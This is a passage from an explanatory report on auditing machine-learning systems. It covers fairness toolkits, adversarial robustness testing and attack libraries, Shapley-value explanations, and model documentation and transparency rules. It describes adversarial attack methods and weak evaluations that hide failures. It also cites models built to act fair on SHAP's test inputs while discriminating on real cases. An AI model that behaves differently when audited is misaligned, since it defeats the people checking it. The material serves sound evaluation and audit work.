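Bias mitigation often achieves little. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on 136 pairings of a dataset with a protected characteristic, using five random data splits for each. They compared every result with an ordinary logistic regression. In a large share of cases, accuracy and fairness measures changed by 0.01 or less. Where fairness improved substantially, accuracy often fell. No method was consistently the best, and some failed to run on certain datasets.

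The outcome depended heavily on how well the other columns predicted the protected characteristic, so a vendor can't pick a method just because it did well in somebody else's study. Simson and colleagues add that such studies repeatedly use the same few datasets, including COMPAS and Adult, despite their known defects.

### How people use the toolkits

Michelle Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits, including AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021). They also questioned practitioners through a focus group, interviews and a survey, and found several gaps between what the toolkits did and what people in industry needed. Wesley Deng and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners to think aloud while they tried out toolkits. The practitioners wanted more help applying general measures to their own product and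 explaining the results to colleagues without technical training.

Maintenance is another difficulty. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 fairness projects from GitHub, of which only 20 (32%) had any code changes in the past year. Of the 62, 30 only measure bias and 32 can also reduce it. Fifty-two handle classification, in which a model sorts cases into categories, while only 10 support language models or other models that process text.

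The sample leaves out private software and draws on only the top ten search results for each keyword. A project without recent changes may also still work well. But *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) cites evaluations in which testers found broken dependencies, where other software that a tool relies on had changed or disappeared. The testers also found thin documentation and tools that required a lot of machine-learning knowledge.

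Johnson and colleagues responded with a chatbot that reviews test plans. In a trial scenario involving a sign-language translator, it flagged that the plan included no older signers. Calculating more measures would not have revealed this omission, because a toolkit can compare only the groups in the data.

### Overlapping groups and small samples

The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Fairlearn and their own framework, RISED, on the same model, which predicted medical emergencies and other adverse events for invented patients. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient who had an event above a random patient who did not. The AUC gap between racial groups was 0.031 with Fairlearn and 0.059 with RISED.

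RISED's figure is larger because it compared groups across race, sex, age and insurance together, not because it is a more sensitive instrument. The gap is between patients aged 75 or over (0.923) and patients whose race was recorded as "other" (0.982), and some patients could belong to both groups. The second group had about 82 people, and the 95% interval for the gap, 0.042 to 0.066, included the framework's limit of 0.05, so the result was "inconclusive". The comparison still shows that an audit by race alone can miss patients whom the model serves worse.

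As in *Gender Shades*, gaps can be larger between combinations of characteristics than between groups defined by one characteristic. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model that predicts whether glaucoma patients will need surgery within six months. Its demographic parity difference was 0.10 by race and 0.07 by gender, but 0.20 across combinations of the two. The model identified 78% of the white women who had surgery but only 45% of the white men, a difference that results by race alone don't show because they combine the two groups.

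Fairlearn can calculate results for every combination of two characteristics if the user supplies both columns, so Souligne and Subbian go too far in saying that existing toolkits do not natively support such analysis. Sample size is a more serious obstacle. Each added characteristic makes the groups smaller and more numerous, and the gap between the highest and lowest results among many small groups tends to be large even when the model treats everyone alike.

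To test whether the gaps in error rates between groups could be due to chance, Souligne and Subbian shuffled the group labels 200 times and recalculated the gaps. After adjusting for the patients' other characteristics, the real gaps were no larger than the shuffled ones. Souligne and Subbian warn that this does not show that the model is fair, because the check gives reassuring results regardless of how the model works when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

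An auditor then has to decide whether a gap justifies changing the model. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule based on four quantities: the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a level worth acting on, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of positive cases in the smaller group. The result is a recommendation to mitigate the gap, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing.

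They applied it to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Judged by the size of the gap alone, 32 of the audits called for mitigation. Under the new rule, 8 did, and the recommendation for most of the others changed to collecting more data. The ranking model would probably get that recommendation too if the tester had submitted only 20 applications from each sex.

Nobody knows the right answer for those 38 audits, so the main evidence for the rule comes from simulations. In these, the rule raised false alarms in 3.7% of cases and missed 4.8% of real biases, compared with 37.4% and 16.1% when decisions were based only on the size of the gap. The rule did poorly where real bias was very rare. In that setting, a version with tuned thresholds waited too long, and the losses from its decisions were about 54% higher than the lowest possible. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may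 call for action before the evidence is complete. Each month of data collection prolongs the harm to people whom a biased model rejects.

### What the toolkits need

To run a full analysis, a toolkit needs group labels, outcomes and a fixed decision. Many organisations lack at least one of these.

Employers often do not record applicants' race or disability, so an auditor may have to assign group labels afterwards, as in *Gender Shades*.

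Outcomes are systematically missing. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, so it cannot tell from its own records how many good applicants the ranking model turned away. The COMPAS data had the same problem, because people in jail have little opportunity to be arrested again. ProPublica's journalists subtracted time in custody from their follow-up period but could not observe what detained people would have done if released.

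A fixed decision requires a known cut-off, and the results hold only for that cut-off. When Bellibatlu and colleagues moved the cut-off of their medical model from 0.5 to 0.1, 19.9% of patients changed category. With a shift of 0.05, only about 2% did. A vendor who tests the ranking model at one cut-off therefore knows little about how it will treat women at an employer who chooses a much stricter one.

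These requirements keep the toolkits in the middle of a system's life, from data processing to validation. The worst mistake may happen earlier, during value proposition and problem formulation, when there are no decisions to measure yet. Bellibatlu and colleagues recall a widely used American program that directed patients to extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict spending on health care, and black patients with poor access to care cost less than their illnesses would suggest, so the program passed them over. Its predictions of spending were calibrated within groups, so the standard checks would not have caught the mistake of using spending as a stand-in for need.

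The toolkits also miss deployment, but they can be useful again in monitoring, if someone keeps recording decisions, groups and outcomes.

IBM recommends AI Fairness 360 only for allocation or risk assessment problems with clearly defined protected groups, where a statistical idea of equal treatment makes sense. Even then, IBM describes the software as a starting point for a wider discussion among the people involved. Fairlearn's documentation says that nobody can fully remove bias from a system or guarantee that it is fair, because many of the causes are social. Microsoft's researchers wrote a separate checklist for the questions that come before any measurement.

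## Tools for testing robustness and explaining predictions, since 2016

Fairness toolkits compare a model's decisions across groups of people. Two other kinds of software, which emerged around 2016, can examine one decision at a time. Robustness tools alter an input to test whether the decision changes. Explanation tools estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the decision.

### What a robustness claim has to specify

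According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a robustness claim needs an object, a condition and an acceptance criterion. "The ranking model is robust" is too vague to test, but the vendor could claim that version 3 of the model (the object) keeps at least 98% of its pass-or-fail decisions (the criterion) when applications contain up to three spelling mistakes (the condition).

A test of the model alone will miss faults in the software that extracts text from applicants' PDF files. A model that handles accidental spelling mistakes could still be misled by keywords that some applicants deliberately paste in as white text on a white background. The 98% figure also counts all changed decisions equally, so it would not show if most of them affected people writing in a second language.

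### Worst cases, random changes and proofs

In a worst-case test, the tester limits how much each input may change and looks for the most damaging change within that limit. For example, a linear model might have three inputs with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and accept a case if its score, the weighted sum of the inputs, is above zero. If each input may change by at most 0.1, the most damaging change is to lower the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1. This reduces the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.35, so a case with a score of 0.3 drops to −0.05 and the model rejects it.

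No change within the bound can lower a case's score from 0.4 to below 0.05. This calculation is a simple certificate, a proof that no such change alters the decision.

Random changes do much less damage. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight equally likely combinations lowers the score by 0.3 or more. The case with a score of 0.3 would therefore pass seven random trials in eight but fail the worst-case test. The gap between worst-case and random changes grows with the number of inputs. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the worst change to such a picture moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change with the same bound.

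Tests with common corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, are closer to random trials than to worst-case tests. The tester applies each corruption at several strengths and averages the model's accuracy. This suits a model that uses camera images taken in bad weather, where nobody is trying to fool it. Worst-case tests suit systems that someone has a motive to fool, such as a model that screens job applicants.

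Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that finding the exact worst case is usually impractical for neural networks, even those with a single layer. Testers instead approximate it by searching, most often with projected gradient descent. The program calculates which small change to the input would increase the model's error fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves back inside the bound if the step went outside it, and repeats. Researchers call such a search an attack, and they call an altered input that causes the model to make a mistake an adversarial example.

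Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack gives an upper bound on this share, because a better search might succeed where the attack failed. Certificates give a lower bound, which is often far below the true value. If a model classifies all 100 test pictures correctly, an attack changes 40 of its answers, and certificates cover 35 of the pictures, then its robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%.

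The bound must be small enough that the right answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, researchers usually let each colour value change by up to 8/255 of its range, which people can barely see. Job applications have no such unit. A change of 0.1 in "years of experience" is trivial, whereas removing a nursing licence changes who should get the job. An auditor of the ranking model would first have to list changes that should not matter, such as a new font or a synonym. Testers of chat models have the same difficulty with prompts and use different tools.

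### Attack libraries

CleverHans, begun in 2016, was an early collection of attacks and defences. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's faces for the answer. The CleverHans documentation compares the horse to a model that scores very well on familiar data without understanding the task. Foolbox, from the University of Tübingen, also supplies attacks, many of which look for the smallest change to an input that alters a model's decision.

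The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is broader. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences. Some of the attacks alter inputs, while others tamper with training data, copy a model through repeated queries, or extract information about the people in the training data. The Linux Foundation also lists three robustness metrics, one certification metric and one verification metric. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, version 1.0 extended ART from neural networks to conventional models and from images to tables. An auditor could therefore use it on a model that ranks applicants from a table of their data.

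ART is also better maintained than CleverHans. Version 1.20.1 of ART came out in July 2025, and the project listing *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows code changes that December. Snyk, a software-security company, rated CleverHans inactive and noted that its last release was three years old. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists the last change to CleverHans's code as April 2024.

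Even a maintained tool can put its user at risk. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1. One component loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the tester's system. Auditors have particular reason to worry because they load models that other people built.

### How weak tests made defences look strong

Users of an attack library choose the attack and its settings, and a poor choice makes a model look safe. Suppose the builder of the linear model adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient, which guides the search, is zero. The attack never leaves its starting point and finds no failures. But moving each of the three inputs by 0.1 can lower the score by 0.35, as it could before the rounding was added.

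*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Against a rounding step, for example, they would keep the rounding when they computed the model's output and ignore it when they computed the gradient. Under these attacks, six of the seven defences, each tested alone, had accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh had 55%.

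The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data. One still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. This was far from secure, but the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a misleading test. One is that random guessing finds failures that the gradient search misses. Another is that the attack fails even when it may change the input without limit, which should defeat any classifier. They warned that the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) because some misleading defences show none of the signs.

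Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that leaves less to the tester's judgement. It runs four attacks in turn. Two are gradient searches that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest change to the input that causes an error, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, so useless gradients do not affect it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two of the models, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%.

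One cause was that when a model's raw outputs are very large, the computer rounds its confidence to 100% and the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein divided one published model's outputs by a constant, which changed none of its decisions but made a previously ineffective attack work.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its organisers test each submitted model, and users can download many of the models. The organisers exclude models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an internal search loop, because no standard test evaluates them reliably. Developers may also tune their models to a fixed test, so the organisers accept results from outsiders who design an attack for a particular model, and the RobustBench software flags results that may be unreliable.

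Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Its main drawback for outside auditors is that three of its four attacks need the model's gradients, which a vendor may refuse to provide.

Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56% in early 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the best model published up to 2024, the latest year the survey covers.

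Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design. With the usual bounds, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on the larger ImageNet collection and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points when the designs match exactly. Papers on robust models rarely report this gap, so a buyer can't easily tell how much accuracy is lost.

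### From a test result to an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to list everything that a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated every requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% were "agree" or "strongly agree".

The libraries serve one of the requirements, which is to probe the model with attacks, noise and other stresses. Most of the others concern the decisions and records around such a test. For example, an audit should establish who chose the acceptance criterion and who can stop the system if it fails. It should also specify which changes require a new test and establish whether a fix for robustness has made the model less accurate or less fair. If the vendor's 98% claim passed a test in March and the vendor retrained the model in April,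 the test result would be correct but would give an auditor in May no basis for a conclusion about the current model.

The researchers added a 44th requirement after two respondents pointed out that auditors often cannot inspect components made by other companies. For example, the ranking model might rely on a CV reader from a supplier that could change it without notice. Under the new requirement, the auditor must identify such components, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how any lack of access limits the audit's conclusion.

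The list is useful for showing how much of an audit lies outside the test, but the survey is weak evidence that the list contains the right requirements. Only about 8% of the people invited replied. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about four-fifths had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness. The statements they rated were also hard to disagree with, such as that auditors should check the quality of their data. Agreement never fell below 71.88%, so the ratings give little help to an auditor who can meet only half the requirements and must choose which ones. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit or checked whether two auditors who follow them would reach the same conclusion.

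In the survey, the requirement that an audit should "apply" training methods that improve robustness received the second-lowest agreement, 73.44%. One respondent complained in a written comment of "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final wording, the auditor instead assesses whether the developer's methods work.

### How a Shapley value divides up a prediction

A robustness test can show that a decision changes, but an auditor may also want to know which inputs the model relied on. LIME, released in 2016, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to a single case. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the features (the model's inputs) as the members and the prediction as the earnings.

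A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Suppose the ranking model gives an applicant a score of 0.30 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.50 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.70 with both.

| Order | Change when A appears | Change when B appears |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
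| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the applicant's score and the starting point of 0.30. Together the features raise the score by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits that bonus equally. With n features, the general formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

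Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of feature i, and v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The sum covers every set S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the software usually has to estimate the result.

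The formula is appealing because no other way of dividing the whole difference meets these three conditions. Features that always contribute equally get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of each model's values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that game theorists regard the third condition as mainly a mathematical convenience.

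### The dispute over what the values mean

A model can't run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill the gap in one of two ways. The conditional version averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known features. The interventional version uses values from other people, whether or not those values fit the applicant's known features.

The choice matters when features are related. Suppose the ranking model does not use applicants' sex but gives lower scores to applicants with a hobby that is common among women. The conditional version can give sex a non-zero value because sex helps to predict the hobby, while the interventional version always gives it zero.

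Kumar and colleagues criticize both versions. Suppose feature B in the example is sex, and the vendor adds a column C that always matches it. Every applicant's score stays the same, but under the conditional version B's value falls from 0.15 to about 0.07 because B now shares its credit with C. Even their combined value is only 0.13. Two auditors could therefore report different influences for sex in what is effectively the same model, depending on which columns they counted.

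The interventional version tests the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. A dishonest vendor can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates. SHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

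Their broader objection is that Shapley values may suggest where to look but don't answer the specific questions auditors ask, such as whether someone processed a feature incorrectly, whether the model relies on a coincidence in the training data, or whether it is biased.

Shapley values also don't tell applicants how to improve. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the population. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, and the Shapley value of x is +2. That person might conclude that raising x would help, but any change would lower the score.

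Studies of users support part of this criticism. Kumar and colleagues describe one in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a separate criticism based on logic. It shows that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, defined as those that belong to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction. For example, a model might accept anyone who has a degree or has passed a test, where half of all applicants have a degree and half, independently, have passed the test. For an applicant with a degree who failed the test, the degree alone guarantees acceptance, so the test result is irrelevant. The Shapley values are nevertheless 0.375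 for the degree and −0.125 for the test.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can even outrank a relevant one in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. How often this happens in models people use remains an open question. A defender of Shapley values could argue that the −0.125 is meaningful because the failed test reduced the applicant's chances while the degree was unknown.

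Defenders of Shapley values generally answer that users must first decide what they want to know. Hugh Chen and colleagues, including both creators of SHAP, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither way of filling the gap is better in general. They preferred the interventional version for explaining a lender's model and the conditional one for finding patterns in biological data. In 2019, Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly had proposed that users choose an explicit comparison group, so that the values explain why an applicant scored lower than, for example, the people who were hired. Christopher Frye and colleagues suggested using knowledge of cause and effect to rule out some of the orders, which would stop a redundant copy of a feature from receiving credit. Kumar and colleagues considered the reliance on causal knowledge a limitation too, because the results then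 depend on how much the user already knows.

The two sides are fairly close in practice, because Kumar and colleagues also accept Shapley values in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. The replies deal well with the choice between the two versions but less well with the objection about auditors' questions. An auditor who wants to know whether the ranking model treats a woman's application differently would do better to submit matched applications than to interpret an average over thousands of imaginary ones. SHAP is more useful for choosing which details to vary in the matched applications. If "netball club" has a large negative value, the auditor can change that line in a few hundred applications and see whether the scores change.

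## Documentation: datasheets, model cards and their successors, since 2018

An auditor can use matched applications to find out that the ranking model marks down women who list a netball club. The auditor cannot learn from the scores why the vendor trained the model on one firm's past hiring decisions, whether anybody objected, or which alternatives the vendor tried and dropped. If nobody recorded this, an auditor who arrives after release has to rely on the memories of whoever still works there. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard such records as optional and time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once.

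In 2018 researchers proposed three templates for keeping them: datasheets for datasets, model cards for trained models, and FactSheets for finished services.

### Three templates

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it and who paid for it, what each record contains, how they collected and cleaned the records, which uses they advise against, and who will maintain the dataset. For the ranking model, the most useful answers would probably be which firms the applications came from and whether the vendor kept the raw records after cleaning them. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

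The researchers revised the questions after testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread these across the stages of making a dataset. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. Auditors can also check these facts more easily than a developer's legal opinion.

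A model card describes a trained model in one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) divides the card into nine sections and puts most weight on test results for separate groups and combinations of groups, as in *Gender Shades*. One example in the paper is a classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated such terms much more evenly. Developers therefore need to update the card with every release.

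*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) argues that customers need documentation of the whole service, because a service may combine several models, and components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The template is based on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard, which usually rely on the manufacturers' own tests. It covers purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage. Lineage is the record of which version ran on a given date, how often the supplier retrained the service, on what data and why. An auditor investigating a past decision would need these details.

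The table matches the fields to the lifecycle stages they record.

| Template | Fields | Lifecycle stage |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation | Problem formulation |
| Datasheet | Composition; collection process | Data collection |
| Datasheet | Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Data processing |
| Datasheet | Uses; distribution; maintenance | Deployment and monitoring, but of the dataset only |
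| Model card | Intended use | Problem formulation |
| Model card | Training data | Data collection and processing |
| Model card | Model details | Statistical modelling |
| Model card | Factors; metrics; evaluation data; quantitative analyses | Validation |
| Model card | Ethical considerations; caveats and recommendations | Advice for deployment |
| FactSheet | Purpose | Problem formulation |
| FactSheet | Performance; safety; security | Testing and validation |
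| FactSheet | Lineage | Modelling, deployment and monitoring |

No heading in a model card covers the value proposition stage, when someone decides whether to build the system at all. Mitchell and colleagues assume that, before anyone publishes a card, a careful review has found that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in most of a FactSheet while developers built the service, but Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their choices as they wrote. Auditors have reason to want both automated and handwritten documentation, since software records versions, dates and settings more reliably than people do, but only a person can explain why a vendor chose one firm's hiring records over another's.

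### A model card for the ranking model

The vendor's card might look like this, with invented figures.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3, March 2026. Combines many small decision trees. Questions to the vendor's compliance department. |
| Intended use | Ranking applications for warehouse jobs, for a recruiter to review. Not for other occupations or for automatic rejection. |
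| Factors | Results by sex and age. Race and disability also matter, but the test applications have no labels for them. |
| Metrics | Share of applications scoring above a cut-off of 0.6. |
| Evaluation data | 400 invented applications, 200 from women and 200 from men. Half of each group are aged 40 or over. |
| Training data | 60,000 applications to one warehouse firm, 2014 to 2023. Men made up 88% of the people hired. |
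| Quantitative analyses | Women 30%, men 45%. Women under 40: 36%; women 40 or over: 24%; men under 40: 46%; men 40 or over: 44%. Margins of error for the four smaller groups: 8 to 10 points. |
| Ethical considerations | Scores affect people's livelihoods. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the model. |
| Caveats and recommendations | Results hold only for a cut-off of 0.6. Employers should repeat the test at their own cut-off. |

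An auditor could quickly learn from this card that the selection rates contradict the brochure's claim of equal treatment, and could find a possible cause in the training data. The card also shows that older women do worst, which results broken down by sex alone would have hidden.

The card omits why the vendor treated past hiring as the measure of a good applicant, who approved the release, and how versions 1 and 2 performed. Mitchell and colleagues let developers adapt the sections and withhold proprietary details, and they accept that some can't fully describe their training data. A vendor could therefore leave out the 88% figure and still publish a recognisable model card.

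### How completely developers fill them in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to determine which sections developers had filled in.

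| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 models by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A completed section may still be of little use to an auditor. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered misuse or unsuitable uses. Evaluation sections tended to give overall results without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues considered essential. Model-building software generated about 85% of the environmental sections.

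A basic model card takes little time to write. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. But an outsider working that quickly can use only what the developers have already disclosed. Recovering decisions they never recorded would take far longer, if it is possible at all.

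Model cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them for 67% of models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had one in January 2026, but describes the cards' quality as highly uneven.

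It is less clear that the content has improved. Of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% had nothing on how to interpret the model's workings. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. These samples are too small, and too different from Liang and colleagues' collection, to establish a trend. Counting completed fields can also make documentation look better than it is. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which examined machine-readable inventories of models' components, found many descriptions that were not meaningful.

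*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators of datasets on public data repositories were most thorough in documenting a dataset's uses and purpose. They were least thorough about how they had collected and processed it, which is the information an auditor most needs.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download. The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence about the companies behind the best-known chatbots. Academic researchers award each company up to 100 points for disclosing specific information. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products build on.

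*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69, and most companies scored between 26 and 46. IBM, whose researchers had proposed FactSheets, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

The 13 companies earned only 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use their models, and 26% for the computing power behind them. Eight earned no points for data properties, which include the dataset's size and languages. The companies did much better on the release of their models (69%), a category that includes terms of use and lists of changes.

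Twelve companies published test results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM gave outsiders enough code and prompts to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so an auditor reading the documents can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it.

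The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since made many of their criteria stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. The fall is therefore weak evidence that companies became more secretive, although some did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. Fewer companies also submitted reports when the researchers contacted them, with 14 of 19 doing so in 2024 and 7 of 23 in 2025.

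A high score does not guarantee that an auditor can get the information or that it is true. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. Disclosures are also scattered. For the six companies that submitted no report, the researchers supplemented their own search with a software agent, which found extra information on an average of 13 criteria per company.

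### System cards and legal files

A chatbot's behaviour depends on its model and on the developer's standing instructions and filters, which the developer can change without retraining the model. A system card covers the whole product, often with results from safety tests. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, in which it described how outside experts tried to get dangerous answers from the model and what the company did to prevent such answers. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power it had used and how it had built the dataset.

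Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were two of only three companies to publish evidence on how well their safety measures worked, yet each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information on data, computing power and other resources. An auditor could learn from such documents how a model behaved in the developer's tests, but very little about what caused that behaviour.

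The EU AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Under Annex IV, the provider must compile a technical file before it puts the system on the market. The file covers the system's purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and cleaning of the training data, human oversight, and the plan for monitoring the system after release. The annex names datasheets as a way to describe the data. It also requires dated test reports signed by the people responsible.

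The provider must keep the file for ten years and use it in the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. In December 2026, the ranking model's vendor therefore has another year to prepare.

Duties for general-purpose models began earlier, on 2 August 2025. Providers of new models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, while providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of this documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

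The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for documenting a model. A company that signs up to this part of the code records the model's architecture and size, how it trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used. These are largely the subjects on which companies did worst in the index.

Developers need not publish the form, so it will not necessarily improve their scores. Regulators can request the complete form, companies that build on the model receive a shorter selection, and the public is entitled only to a separate summary of the training content. A journalist who audits a system from outside will still depend on what the developer chooses to put in its model card or system card.

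### Documenting the audit

Audit reports can be as incomplete as model cards. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", on which auditors would state who they are, what they examined, how they examined it, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the work, and who reviewed it. Most of the published evaluation reports that the researchers compared with this list lacked important context, including the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access to the model.

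Without the omitted details, readers can't judge how much weight a result deserves. Suppose a report finds no evidence of bias in the ranking model. The finding deserves little weight if the vendor paid for the work, chose the 400 test applications and could veto publication. It deserves much more if a university chose the applications and could publish whatever it found. Both reports might contain identical selection rates, and readers could distinguish them only with an audit card.

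Auditors fill in audit cards themselves, so they could misreport their independence much as a vendor could misreport its test results. Readers can sometimes check a claim of independence with the developer, but only five of the 13 companies in the index disclosed which outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

### Checking a document against the system

The main objection to all these documents is that the party under audit writes them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' integrity, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. Gebru and colleagues likewise do not offer a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. IBM, for example, published an error rate for its face classifier that was far lower than the one outside auditors measured.

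The usual reply is that a written claim gives auditors something to test, and the IBM case supports this too. IBM had published its method along with the figure, so the auditors could see that it had left out the cases where the classifier was less confident.

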